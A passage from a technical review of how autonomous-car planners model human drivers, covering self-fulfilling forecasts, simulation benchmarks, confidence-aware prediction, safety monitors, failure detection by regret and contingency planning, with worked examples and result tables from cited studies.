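| Idealised drives, mixed with the planner's own | Partly according to a planner that knew the person's true reward | Reached the reward-based planner's performance, with about ten times as much data |

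The reward-based planner merged ahead even before it had any data on interactions. Its human model penalized being close to another car, so it predicted that the person would make room when the robot car moved over. The network had no such structure, and after training on solitary driving, its predictions hardly changed when the robot car's plan changed. The indirect term in the calculation was therefore close to zero, and the planner using it let the person pass.

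The drives at constant speed improved the reward-based model but did not help the network merge. In these drives, the person adjusted slightly to a nearby car, and the network did not extrapolate from this to the strong influence that the merge required. The reward-based model could extrapolate because the same penalty applies at every distance. Swamy and colleagues caution that the reward-based model would probably have failed too if its early data had led it to ignore other cars.

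Engineers often retrain a model on the planner's own drives, because a planner creates situations that are missing from the original data. Small errors in those situations can compound. In this experiment, retraining failed because the first network predicted that the planner's car would have no influence on people. The planner therefore never attempted the merge, so the new drives contained no example of a person making room, and the next network was no better.

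Retraining in this way corrects optimistic errors much more readily than pessimistic ones. The planner tries a merge when the model is too optimistic about it, and the result goes into the data, but it avoids a merge when the model is too pessimistic, so that error can last indefinitely. Swamy and colleagues' network was too pessimistic, which delayed the robot car but did not lead it into a reckless merge. Retraining should work better against exploitation, since the planner keeps choosing the overestimated plans. But a real car would have to carry out those plans around people to reveal the errors, and after engineers corrected one overestimate, the planner could find another.

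Deliberate exploration would fill the gap, but it means trying merges that the model predicts will go badly. Swamy and colleagues suggest that if an ideal planner would drive as people do, recordings of people driving among other people could replace the idealised drives. Such recordings would contain real merges, but they would also bring back the confusion between observing a merge and imposing one.

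### A wrong forecast that earned more

Swamy and colleagues then modified the simulated person in eight ways that broke the reward-based model's assumptions. One version couldn't see cars in its blind spots, and another looked only one step ahead. A third could accelerate and turn only half as hard, and a fourth stopped abruptly when another car came close behind it. The most hostile version tried to stay just in front of the robot car instead of keeping away from it.

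The reward-based planner did better at first with every version. With enough data, the planner that used the network matched it in most cases but never did better, even though the network's data included idealised drives where possible. The reward-based planner's advantage did not come from predicting people more accurately. Its model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down considerably. The planner merged ahead because of this prediction and got more reward over the whole drive than the planner that used the network.

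The error helped because the planner looked only a few steps ahead, and merging ahead paid off later than that. Some invented scores show how this can happen:

| Manoeuvre | Predicted score over the planner's horizon | Actual score over that horizon | Actual score for the whole drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Let the person pass | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The optimistic model predicts 4 points for merging and 3 for waiting, so the planner merges and finishes the drive with 10 points. A correct model would predict only 2 points for merging, so the planner would wait and finish with 7. Removing the 2 points of model optimism would lower the planner's total by 3 points.

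This is a coincidence of two errors, and an engineer couldn't rely on it. In a different situation, the same two errors could make the car merge when waiting was better over both periods. The higher score also depends on the reward that Swamy and colleagues wrote. A heavier penalty for forcing one's way in front of an aggressive driver might have favoured waiting. They expect that networks would usually outperform the reward-based model given enough of the right data, and they stress that they studied a single task with hypothetical people. Still, the result shows that a better forecast doesn't always produce a better plan.

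Models trained with the original driver showed a similar pattern when tested with the modified drivers. Several of the modified drivers were slower, which made it easier to merge ahead of them. The reward-based model kept predicting that the driver would make room, so its planner kept merging, while the network's predictions got worse because the new behaviour differed from its training data.

### Forecasts that come true because the car forces them

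In an earlier version of the study, the robot car started behind the person and tried to get them to move out of its lane. Swamy and colleagues replaced this task because most wrong predictions still led to the right plan, which was to drive up behind the person, who then moved aside. The researchers note that random predictions would be as useful as accurate ones in such a task, so a planner's success there is no evidence that its human model is good.

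Suppose a model predicts that the driver behind will slow down in 97% of merges of a certain kind, and the car makes 1,000 of them. In 600, the driver slows willingly. In another 370, the driver had meant to hold speed but brakes hard because the car is already moving across. The remaining 30 end in a swerve or a collision. The 97% forecast was correct, and it was the right kind of forecast because it gave the chance that a driver slows if the car is made to merge. But a log that records only whether drivers slowed down doesn't distinguish the 370 who braked hard from the 600 who yielded willingly.

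The problem gets worse if engineers train the next model on those outcomes. The new model then has 970 examples of drivers making room, and the planner may rely on it to choose smaller gaps. Its forecasts will still be correct at those gaps as long as drivers can brake in time. Drivers may also learn to keep clear of a pushy car, as people did with Carroll and colleagues' cooking agents. Later recordings will then show drivers holding back, which will make the model look even more accurate.

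Engineers can reduce this problem by recording how late and how hard each driver braked and training the model to predict this too. The planner's reward must then penalize hard braking. Without that penalty, greater accuracy could make the car more aggressive, because the planner could use a perfect model to calculate exactly how small a gap it could force its way into without a crash.

### Which behaviour has to be accurate

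Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, distinguish what a person would prefer to do in an interaction from what the person is able to do. This distinction offers a way to describe what those 370 drivers experienced. A driver who eases off is still within the preferred range. A driver who brakes hard has left that range but is still doing something feasible. If the car's behavior requires an impossibly fast reaction, the driver has no feasible response and the interaction may end in a crash.

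They argue that a model should be most accurate about the behaviour that most affects an interaction's safety, its performance and people's satisfaction with it. In one of their examples, a robot that helps someone unload a dish rack needs a good model of how people move their arms, or the handovers will be clumsy. In a tea-making task where people arranged their own movements, such a model would have made no difference, but it mattered how quickly people understood what the robot was about to do.

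In traffic, a simple model may be enough for following another car in its lane, provided it keeps speeds and distances within the usual human range. But it must also include the occasional late reaction or violent braking. Markkula and Dogar warn that a model that portrays drivers as too benign could produce an automated car that isn't defensive enough. The model needn't explain why people react late, as long as it gives late reactions a realistic probability. Merging probably requires more, including drivers who pursue consistent goals, signal their intentions and respond to other people's signals. Markkula and Dogar present this list as a hypothesis to test.

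Markkula and Dogar do not object to machine-learned models as such. A network may capture everything that matters about human behaviour, but researchers cannot tell from the network alone which aspects those are. Until researchers find out, engineers cannot know whether the network is fit for its purpose. Markkula and Dogar suggest removing one ability at a time from a simulated driver and observing which removals change the outcomes of interactions.

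They argued their case with examples but did not run this test. A planner's search also makes the test harder to apply, because what matters depends on which plans the car considers. A driver's reaction time may hardly affect ordinary merges but become decisive once the search finds a merge that leaves half a second to react. Engineers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the planner. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) take up the argument in their review, *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, observing that large efforts to improve forecasting now often yield gains of less than 3%, and that people interact well in traffic without forecasting as accurately as a machine.

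### Simulated traffic is another human model

Testing a planner and its human model in a simulator requires a second human model to control the other cars. nuPlan, a widely used benchmark, runs 15-second scenes that begin from real recordings. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the other vehicles can either replay their recorded movements without reacting or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a hand-written rule. Pedestrians and cyclists never react, because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". The benchmark therefore can't test how they respond to the car.

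The IDM sets a car's acceleration to

a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)² ]

where a is its normal maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed it wants, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap it wants. The exponent δ sets how quickly acceleration tails off as the car nears its desired speed. If a car is already at that speed when another cuts in and leaves half the desired gap, the brackets contain 1 − 1 − 4, so it brakes at 4a. It will do so every time. An IDM car never looks at a phone or speeds up to shut someone out, and because it responds only to the vehicle ahead, it also ignores a car that is merely edging towards its lane.

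Researchers have run the same planners in different kinds of traffic. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) compared recorded traffic with IDM traffic. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared IDM traffic with traffic driven by a neural network that imitates human driving. Scores are out of 100, and the two comparisons used different scenes:

| Planner | CaRL: recorded traffic | CaRL: IDM traffic | nuPlan-R, hard scenes: IDM traffic | nuPlan-R, hard scenes: learned traffic |
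|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver's recorded path | 93.5 | 80.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (imitates human driving) | 84.6 | 76.1 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitates human driving) | 89.6 | 82.7 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| CaRL (learns by trial and error) | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |

*MDG* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for the first comparison, with PlanTF falling from 84.3 to 77.0 and Diffusion Planner from 89.9 to 82.8.

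The human driver's path also lost 13 points when IDM cars replaced the recorded traffic, even though it was fixed in advance, with no search and no human model. IDM cars go where the original drivers did not, and a fixed path can't avoid them. The planners' drops therefore can't be read simply as the loss of a weakness they had exploited. The imitating planners lost fewer points than the human path. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the imitating planners' drop to difficulty adapting to reactive traffic after training on recordings.

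PDM-Closed's fall of 8 points in learned traffic looks more like exploitation, but it may be a kind of overfitting. The fall is more striking because it happened on the hard scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues explain in *Driving is a Game* that the benchmark's designers chose the scenes where PDM-Closed did worst, so a change of traffic might have been expected to help it. Peng and colleagues suggest that rule-based planners may benefit from the simplicity of IDM traffic, and PDM-Closed's rules may suit that traffic. It doesn't exploit a model of human response as influence-aware planners do, because it forecasts that every other car will keep its current velocity and so can't choose a plan in the expectation that another car will yield.

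The learned traffic has its own bias toward planners that drive as the original person did, because only the cars most involved with the planner's car follow the network and the rest replay their recordings. The learned cars do look more human than IDM cars by several measures, such as how often vehicles come close to colliding, so nuPlan-R is a more realistic test. But these measures don't show that a learned driver would respond realistically to a merge no human attempted. None of these scores measures model optimism, because they record the result each planner obtained but not the result it had predicted.

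*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the problem. Its benchmark tested driving networks trained by self-play, in which copies of one network control every car, with eight kinds of traffic in 1,000 highly interactive scenes. A network trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions in traffic made up of self-play cars, but about ten times as many in traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Training for up to 100 billion steps brought no steady improvement in IDM traffic, and a more complex reward made the gap larger.

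Training these networks is a long search for behaviour that works with one kind of driver, even though they don't search through plans while driving. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the networks overfit to that driver. The collision figures support this, although self-play cars may also be unusually good at avoiding one another. The overall scores are less informative because part of the self-play planner's drop, from 59.5 with self-play traffic to 46.7 with IDM traffic, reflects harder traffic. PDM-Closed, which had never trained with either, also fell, from 29.1 to 24.0.

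Training with a wider range of drivers is one remedy. Distelzweig and colleagues point to GigaFlow, a self-play system that varies the reward from car to car so that the network is trained on many driving styles. They describe the resulting planners as robust, though training took ten days and 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Its engineers still have to choose the range of rewards, which determines the kinds of driver the planner trains with.

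## Can the car notice that its human model is failing?

A car will eventually meet a driver unlike any in its training, however many kinds engineers include. But the planner can check its human model on the road by comparing, several times a second, what a person has just done with what the model predicted. If the person keeps doing things to which the model assigned a low probability, the planner can rely on the model less.

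Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues built this check from β in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). In the noisily rational model, β sets how reliably a person picks the better option, but they treat it as confidence in the model instead of a trait of the person. If the model expects people to walk straight to their goal, someone who steps around a coffee spill that the robot hasn't detected looks irrational. A low β then means only that the model can't explain what the person is doing. In a later journal article, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, much the same team (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues) warn that when a person moves in a way the model gave too little probability, a robot's plan may look safe when it isn't.

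### Updating confidence after each action

The planner keeps a short list of possible values for β, about ten in the 2018 system, and a probability b(β) for each. When it observes an action u in state x, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

b_new(β) = P(u | x, β) · b(β) / Σ P(u | x, β′) · b(β′)

Here P(u | x, β) is the probability that the noisily rational model assigns to action u at that value of β, and the sum runs over every value β′ on the list. The update raises the probability of the values that made the action likely and lowers the probability of the others. To forecast the next action, the planner averages the model's predictions over all the values, weighted by their new probabilities.

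Suppose yielding is worth 0 to a driver and not yielding is worth −1, and β is either 5 or 0.1. The model's probability that the driver won't yield is 0.7% if β is 5 and 47.5% if β is 0.1. The planner starts with a 90% probability that β is 5.

| What the driver has done | Belief that β = 5 | Forecast chance of not yielding next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 5% |
| Failed to yield once | 0.11 | 42% |
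| Failed to yield twice | 0.002 | 47% |
| Failed to yield once, then yielded | 0.19 | 38% |

One failure is enough to change the forecast because its probability under the confident version of the model was about 1 in 150. Belief in that version recovers more slowly. After one failure, the driver would have to yield seven times in a row to bring it back above 0.90.

A long run of correct forecasts can make the planner slow to react to a failure. If the driver had yielded ten times before the first failure, the forecast chance of another failure would rise only to 1.3%. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities drift between observations back towards an even split, so that old evidence counts for less. If the planner instead moves its belief only a tenth of the way back to the original 0.90 after every observation, a failure after ten yields raises the forecast chance of another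 failure to 28%.

### The quadcopter and the coffee spill

Fisac and colleagues tested the method by flying a small quadcopter across a room where a person was walking. At high β, the forecast is a narrow track towards the person's goal. As β falls, the forecast spreads out in every direction, and the quadcopter has to leave the person more room.

The planner rejects any path with more than a 1% chance of collision. To save time, it checks the risk at the path's riskiest moment instead of over the whole path. A path with ten moments at 0.9% each would pass, though its total risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this check is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to make up for it.

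The researchers recorded 48 walking paths by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. For comparison, they also ran the planner with β fixed at 0.05 and at 10, which kept its confidence in the human model low in the first case and high in the second.

| What the person did | Distance kept from the person | Time to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a goal the robot knew | Similar for all three planners | Similar for all three |
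| Walked around a spill the robot didn't know about | Updating β kept the quadcopter further away | Updating β was faster |
| Walked to two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three planners | Updating β was several seconds faster |

Updating β helped only when the model was missing something. In those two settings, the planner that updated β was faster and no less safe. Oddly, the planner with permanently low confidence in its model was no slower in the first setting and came closer to people in the second, although wide forecasts should make a robot keep its distance.

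The results have little bearing on merging, because Fisac and colleagues assumed that the person does not react to the robot, and people in replayed recordings can't react anyway. Their model never predicts that a person will yield to the robot, so the planner has no such prediction to exploit. The experiment instead tested whether the confidence estimate helps when the model is wrong about where someone is going. The researchers also demonstrated the method by flying a real quadcopter around a person.

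A newer version can navigate around several people at once. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, ran the calculation on a graphics processor, which updated the forecast for one person about 125 times a second. Their wheeled robot patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 m room with up to five people. At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues fixed this by assuming that anyone standing still would not suddenly move quickly, an assumption that could also be wrong.

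The robot had some near misses, which the paper attributes to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour. The paper also reports that people often adjusted to the robot, something the model leaves out.

### A safety monitor for drivers who react

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to drivers who respond to the car. The simulated car has an influence-aware planner that always treats the other driver as a follower. A separate safety monitor takes over when the car reaches the edge of the unsafe set, which contains the states from which the car can no longer rule out a collision, given the actions the monitor assumes the person might take.

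Engineers find the unsafe set by worst-case reachability, which treats the person as an opponent trying to cause a crash. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, writes the calculation for discrete time steps as

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u_R of min over u_H of V( f(x, u_R, u_H) ) }

The margin g(x) measures how far the current state is from a collision and is negative if the cars are already touching. As before, f gives the next state. V(x) is therefore the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot chooses the best actions for avoiding a collision and the person chooses the worst. The unsafe set contains every state where V(x) is negative.

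How large the set is depends on which actions u_H the person may choose. Suppose a car needs two seconds to merge and the driver behind is closing at 5 m/s. If the monitor trusts a model in which this driver brakes at 1 m/s² or more, the driver will gain at most 8 m during the merge, so a 10 m gap is safe. If the driver might instead accelerate at 3 m/s², they could gain 16 m, and the same gap is unsafe. (This ignores anything the merging car could do to escape, which the full calculation includes.)

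Guarding against every physically possible action keeps the car safe but makes the monitor interrupt constantly. Tian and colleagues' monitor instead uses the human model to exclude unlikely actions, and its confidence in that model determines how many it excludes. It allows for a driver who follows, as the planner assumes, or one who leads and expects the robot to respond. After watching both cars for a short period, the monitor updates a joint belief over the driver's role and whether β is 0.1, 1 or 20. It then discards any driver path whose forecast probability is below a small threshold and computes the unsafe set from the range of steering and acceleration in the remaining paths.

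If the driver is clearly following, few paths remain, so the set is small. If neither role explains the driver's behaviour, β falls, all paths become about equally likely, and the set grows to the full worst case.

Tian and colleagues compared this monitor with one that always used the full worst case. In the roundabout test below, each figure is the average number of time steps per run in which the monitor had control, over 20 simulated interactions:

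| Simulated driver | Full worst case | Set adjusted by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as the model predicts | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Behaves that way with some noise | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Ignores the robot and holds the controls constant | 42.1 | 41.7 |

No run in the table ended in a collision. Overrides followed the same pattern in a highway lane change, falling from 28.3 to 9.2 for the modelled driver but only from 64.8 to 62.3 for the driver who ignored the robot.

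Tian and colleagues then removed each half of the method in turn. Without the confidence term, the monitor kept relying on the model around the driver who ignored the robot, and five of the 20 runs (25%) ended in a collision. With the confidence term but a model in which people never react, there were no collisions, but the monitor took over for 24.7 time steps around the modelled driver. This was slightly more than in the full worst case, because a model in which nobody makes room for the robot poorly predicts a driver who does. The confidence term therefore makes the car less cautious only if the model is right about most people.

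These tests are small. Even if the true collision rate were 14%, 20 runs would have about a 5% chance of containing no collisions. The drivers also suited the method, since one type matched the model exactly and another ignored the robot from the start, so its mismatch with the model was easy to detect early. When Tian and colleagues replayed 200 interactions from real traffic, their unsafe set was much smaller than the full worst-case set, but human drivers still entered it, so the monitor would prevent some ordinary driving.

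### Adding confidence to a neural network

A neural network that forecasts traffic may have no β, but it usually outputs an estimate of its uncertainty. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) divided the variance of forecasts from the network Trajectron++ by β. This leaves the forecast unchanged at β = 1 and makes its spread almost six times as wide at 0.03, the lowest value they allowed.

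The test used two recorded scenes of a kind rare in the network's training data. In one, a driver at an intersection made a U-turn from the rightmost lane. In the other, a driver moved off from a stop sign too early. The surrounding cars stayed put, which had led the network to predict that this car would too. The automated car approached each intersection at 21 m/s and braked if its path crossed anywhere the other car might go within three seconds.

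| | Distance from the stop line when the car detected the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn, fixed confidence | 10.49 m | Collision |
| U-turn, updated confidence | 52.46 m | Stopped before the line |
| Stop sign, fixed confidence | 5.83 m | Collision |
| Stop sign, updated confidence | 47.8 m | Stopped before the line |

Even at its maximum braking of 10 m/s², a car travelling at 21 m/s needs about 22 m to stop, so it needed the earlier warning. But Nakamura and Bansal had tuned the lowest value of β by hand until the car was safe in these same two scenes. They didn't report how often the method would make a car brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

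### Evidence that comes too late

In both of those scenes, the other driver made the first unexpected move while the automated car was still far enough away to stop. In a merge, the automated car moves first, so the planner has to predict how this driver will respond, with no direct evidence until the car starts to cut in.

Suppose the merge takes two seconds, and a yielding driver reacts after half a second and then brakes at 2 m/s². For the first half-second, this driver looks exactly like one who won't yield. After one second, the yielding driver is only 1 m/s slower and 25 cm further back than the other would be. By the time the difference is clear, the merging car may be across the lane line.

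Confidence from before the merge doesn't help much either. A driver who keeps a steady speed in lane is easy to predict, so β will be high when the merge begins, but steady driving doesn't show whether the driver will yield. The car could get better evidence by drifting towards the lane line and waiting for a reaction, as human drivers do.

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes the delay in the safety calculation. In its main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian, with a top speed of 2 m/s, or a Segway rider, with a top speed of 8 m/s. A Segway rider who starts slowly looks like a pedestrian. If the car concludes that the person is a pedestrian and plans accordingly, it may learn too late that the person is on a Segway.

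Their method adds the car's belief about the person to the state x, so the worst-case calculation also works out how the belief could change and how soon. At each step, the person may do anything that fits a type to which the car gives at least a 20% probability. If a type falls below 20%, the calculation leaves out its actions for the time being but allows for the possibility that they will return. They ran 1,000 simulated crossings with people who kept to this rule, and more with people who sometimes acted like a type that the car considered only 5% likely:

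| How the car treats its uncertainty | Failures, person keeps to the rule | Failures, person breaks the rule | Average time, person keeps to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the most likely type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.49 s |
| Always guards against both types | 0% | 0% | 6.27 s |
| Allows for how its belief can change | 0% | 3.3% | 4.73 s |

Allowing for the delay made the car nearly as fast as the optimistic planner and avoided that planner's failures, as long as the car's belief was reliable. When it wasn't, the guarantee no longer applied and 3.3% of crossings failed, and the only car that never failed was the one that ignored its belief.

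In a larger version of this task, Hu and colleagues trained an opponent to defeat the car. The opponent learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief close to 50–50, so the car couldn't identify the opponent's type in time. Few pedestrians would do this on purpose, but someone who hesitates at the kerb could have the same effect.

Hu's 2026 paper deals with the unreliable belief by certifying the safety system only where engineers expect the car to identify people correctly. The certificate comes from counting failures in randomly chosen test runs. For example, 299 runs without a failure would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If the car misjudges people in a few kinds of situation, certifying the whole system means shrinking the safe set everywhere to compensate. Leaving those situations out made the certified set much larger in simulation. The certificate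 still depends on how well the simulated person represents a real one.

### What one number leaves out

A low β shows that the model is failing but doesn't show how. In the worked example, the forecast chance of not yielding levels off at 47.5% however many times the driver refuses, because the noisily rational model never makes the worse option more likely than the better one. If the driver is in a bus and won't let anyone in, the true chance may be close to 100%, so a planner that weighs outcomes by probability would still be too optimistic. Tian and colleagues' monitor avoids this problem because it guards against every action whose forecast probability exceeds a small threshold, and 47.5% is far above that threshold.

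Fisac and colleagues suggest estimating β together with other properties of the person, such as their destination or whether they are distracted, cautious or aggressive. The planner could then infer that a driver is aggressive and predict refusals with confidence. But it can only consider explanations that an engineer has listed, and each one adds computation. If a driver fits none of them, β falls and the forecast spreads in all directions again.

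Self-fulfilling forecasts can also distort the update, as they can distort training. If the car forces its way in and the update counts the other driver's emergency braking as a yield, the probability that β = 5 rises from 0.11 to 0.19 in the example, and the planner estimates that the next merge is safer.

A finer measurement can prevent this. Suppose a network predicts braking of 2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the driver brakes at 6 m/s². If the planner uses only Nakamura and Bansal's two extreme values of β, 1 (full confidence) and 0.03, and starts with a probability of 50% for each, the probability of full confidence drops to about 0.2%. The planner can then detect that its prediction was wrong, but only after the driver has had to brake.

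### Which errors matter to the plan

An automated car makes wrong forecasts all the time, and most of them are harmless. If confidence in the human model falls whenever a distant car changes lanes unexpectedly, the planner will be cautious for no reason. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that responds only to errors that make things worse for the car. The detector should raise an alarm if a neighbouring car that was predicted to go straight turns into the automated car's lane, but not if it turns the other way, even though the forecast was equally wrong.

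The detector comes close to measuring model optimism while the car is driving. It samples M possible futures from the forecast and computes the cost of each with the planner's own cost function, in which a higher cost means a worse or less safe outcome. When the predicted moment arrives, the detector raises an alarm if the actual cost is higher than nearly all of the predicted costs.

Farid and colleagues also derived limits on how often the detector makes mistakes. Suppose an anomaly is a cost in the worst 5% of what the model predicts, and the detector raises an alarm only if the actual cost is at least as high as the worst of 60 samples. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 0.95^60, or 4.6%. But the two limits always add up to 100%, so the limit on missed anomalies is 95.4%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. They attribute this to their method of proof and report that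 the detector did well on both kinds of error in experiments.

In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) tried the same detector on 96 simulated driving scenes, and it flagged every one. They suspect the simulated drivers differed too much from those in the network's training data, making all the predicted costs unrealistic. A detector that compares results with the model's own predictions becomes less useful when those predictions are wrong everywhere.

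They propose measuring regret instead:

regret = max over a of R(a, what the people did) − R(what the car did, what the people did)

R is the planner's reward and a is any plan the car could have chosen. Regret is how much better the car could have done if it had known in advance what people would do. To compare different scenes fairly, Nakamura and colleagues convert the rewards into probabilities. In one scene, the model wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would pull away, and the car changed lanes and crashed. In another, the car swerved sharply to avoid traffic at an intersection. Regret in raw reward was nearly equal for the crash (11.4) and the swerve (11.7), but after the conversion it was higher for the crash, at 0.56 compared with 0.34.

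The 20 scenes with the largest errors in predicted position overlapped by only 35% with the 20 that had the highest regret. An engineer who looked for failures by position error would therefore have missed most of the scenes where a bad forecast led to a bad decision.

Nakamura and colleagues then retrained part of the network on different sets of scenes and tested the planner again on scenes they had held back:

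| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost on held-back scenes with high regret |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
| 20 at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 available | 1.2 |

Retraining on the 20 high-regret scenes cut the collision cost by 65%, about twice the reduction from 20 random scenes. There were only three held-back scenes of this kind, so the exact figures mean little, but it makes sense that the high-regret scenes helped more than the random ones.

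Regret can miss failures when the car influences people, because the formula varies the car's actions but keeps people's actions fixed. Suppose a car forces its way into a lane and the driver behind brakes hard. Regret is calculated by comparing the merge with the car's other options, given that the driver was going to brake hard. Merging may well be the best option, in which case regret is zero. A penalty for making others brake wouldn't change this, because the braking is the same for every plan and the penalty cancels out. Catching the failure would require a forecast of what the driver would have done if the car had waited, and that forecast has to come from a human model.

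Calculating regret also requires knowing what people did, so Nakamura and colleagues do it after the drive. They leave it to future work to build monitors that anticipate such failures. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors that warn in advance. They trained small networks to predict when VAD, a neural network that plans directly from camera images, would choose a path that averaged more than 2 m from the human driver's.

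A monitor that used VAD's internal activity scored 0.868, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler monitor that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal activity to it brought no clear improvement. The planned path is part of the definition of failure here, which could favour the simpler monitor, but adding the internal activity brought no clear improvement for other kinds of failure either, including coming too close to other road users.

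A company could therefore get useful warnings without access to a planner's internals. But a human driver may have had several good options, so a path 2 m from the recorded one isn't necessarily a mistake. The monitors also learned from recorded traffic, which couldn't react to VAD's plans, so they had no examples of a driver refusing to yield to a car following those plans.

The car could also check its model's uncertainty about each action before taking it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a robot that plays the block-stacking game Jenga and avoids actions whose results its learned model can't predict with enough certainty. If every action is too uncertain, the robot stops and asks a person for help. A robot arm can do that safely, but a car halfway into another lane can't simply stop where it is.

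## Can the car stay safe when a person does not respond as predicted?

A car that is halfway into another lane when its forecast turns out wrong has few safe options, so its planner has to make sure in advance that one will be available. Some planners prepare a separate way to continue for each response the person might make, and some guard against the worst response the forecast allows. Others keep a safety margin based on past forecast errors, or avoid plans with uncertain outcomes.

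A car starts to merge into the next lane, where a driver is 12 m behind and closing at 5 m/s. The merge takes three seconds, and the car crosses the lane line halfway through. The car's model of the driver predicts that he will react after half a second and then brake at 2 m/s², so that the two cars are 3.25 m apart and moving at the same speed when the merge ends. But the driver doesn't brake, and if the merging car holds its speed, he will reach it after 2.4 seconds.

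### Planning for more than one response

Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, compared planners in the CARLA driving simulator on three manoeuvres: a left turn across an oncoming car, overtaking, and a right turn into an occupied lane. In each one, the other driver might or might not make room. For the left turn, three of the planners work like this:

- A planner that ignores its influence looks for one fixed path that suits every forecast of the other car. The best such path is to wait outside the junction until the other car has passed.
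- A planner that assumes joint control chooses a path for both cars. It finds a pair of paths in which its own car turns and the other car yields.
- A contingency planner chooses a rule for its own car, such as entering the junction and then turning if the other driver yields or waiting if not.

The contingency planner maximises the average, over the other driver's possible responses, of

log q(all paths) + log N(final position; goal) + log δ(all paths)

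The first term is higher when the cars' combined movements are likely under a learned model, and the second is higher when the car ends up near its goal. The third is a large penalty for breaking a constraint. The joint-control planner adds the same three terms, but it picks the other driver's response instead of averaging over possible responses.

A contingency plan could require a huge list of instructions, one for each thing the other driver might do. Rhinehart and colleagues avoid this with a network that generates each car's next position from all the cars' positions so far, plus a random number for that car. The planner chooses its own car's numbers and leaves the others random. Because each position also depends on what the other cars have just done, the same numbers can make the car turn in one future and wait in another.

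They ran each planner 30 times on each manoeuvre, at places it had not been trained on. A run counted as a success if the car reached its goal as quickly as an expert would, with no near-collision:

| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency plan | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Joint control | 9 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Ignores its influence | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

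The planner that ignored its influence reached the goal in all 90 runs, but always too slowly. It had the simulator's own set of possible paths, so poor forecasts can't explain the delay. The joint-control planner had a near-collision every time the other driver didn't yield.

Replanning doesn't make a joint-control planner safe. At the start of the merge, the driver behind could avoid a collision by braking at about 1 m/s², so the planner includes that braking in its plan. When the driver doesn't brake, the planner makes new plans that require harder braking, 2.8 m/s² at 1.5 seconds and 6.3 m/s² at two seconds. Each plan is physically possible, so the car keeps merging. Shortly after two seconds, no ordinary car could brake hard enough, and the merging car has already been over the line for half a second.

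*Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Veer and colleagues, 2023) also plans paths for both cars, but calls unlimited control over other drivers "obviously naive". Its planner penalises plans that push another car off its forecast path or make it accelerate, brake or jerk. If the penalty rises with the square of the braking, it will be about seven times as high after 1.5 seconds of the merge as at the start, which may be enough to make the planner abandon the merge. But the planner will still merge if the gain outweighs the penalty, and the calculation does not account for whether the other driver will cooperate.

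A contingency planner can handle the merge because the car stays in its own lane for the first 1.5 seconds. By the end of that time, a driver who is going to yield is 2 m/s slower and 1 m further back than one who isn't. The car drifts towards the line, then continues if the driver has slowed down and moves back otherwise. If the car crossed the line after half a second, it would do so while the two kinds of driver still looked identical, and no follow-up plan would help.

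The planner also needs a model in which drivers sometimes refuse to yield. Rhinehart and colleagues trained their model on encounters they had scripted, including some where the automated car kept going even though the other driver hadn't yielded. Recordings of careful human drivers contain few such examples. The other drivers in the tests followed similar scripts, so the results show what contingency planning can do when the model includes the right responses.

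### How a branching plan weighs its fallback

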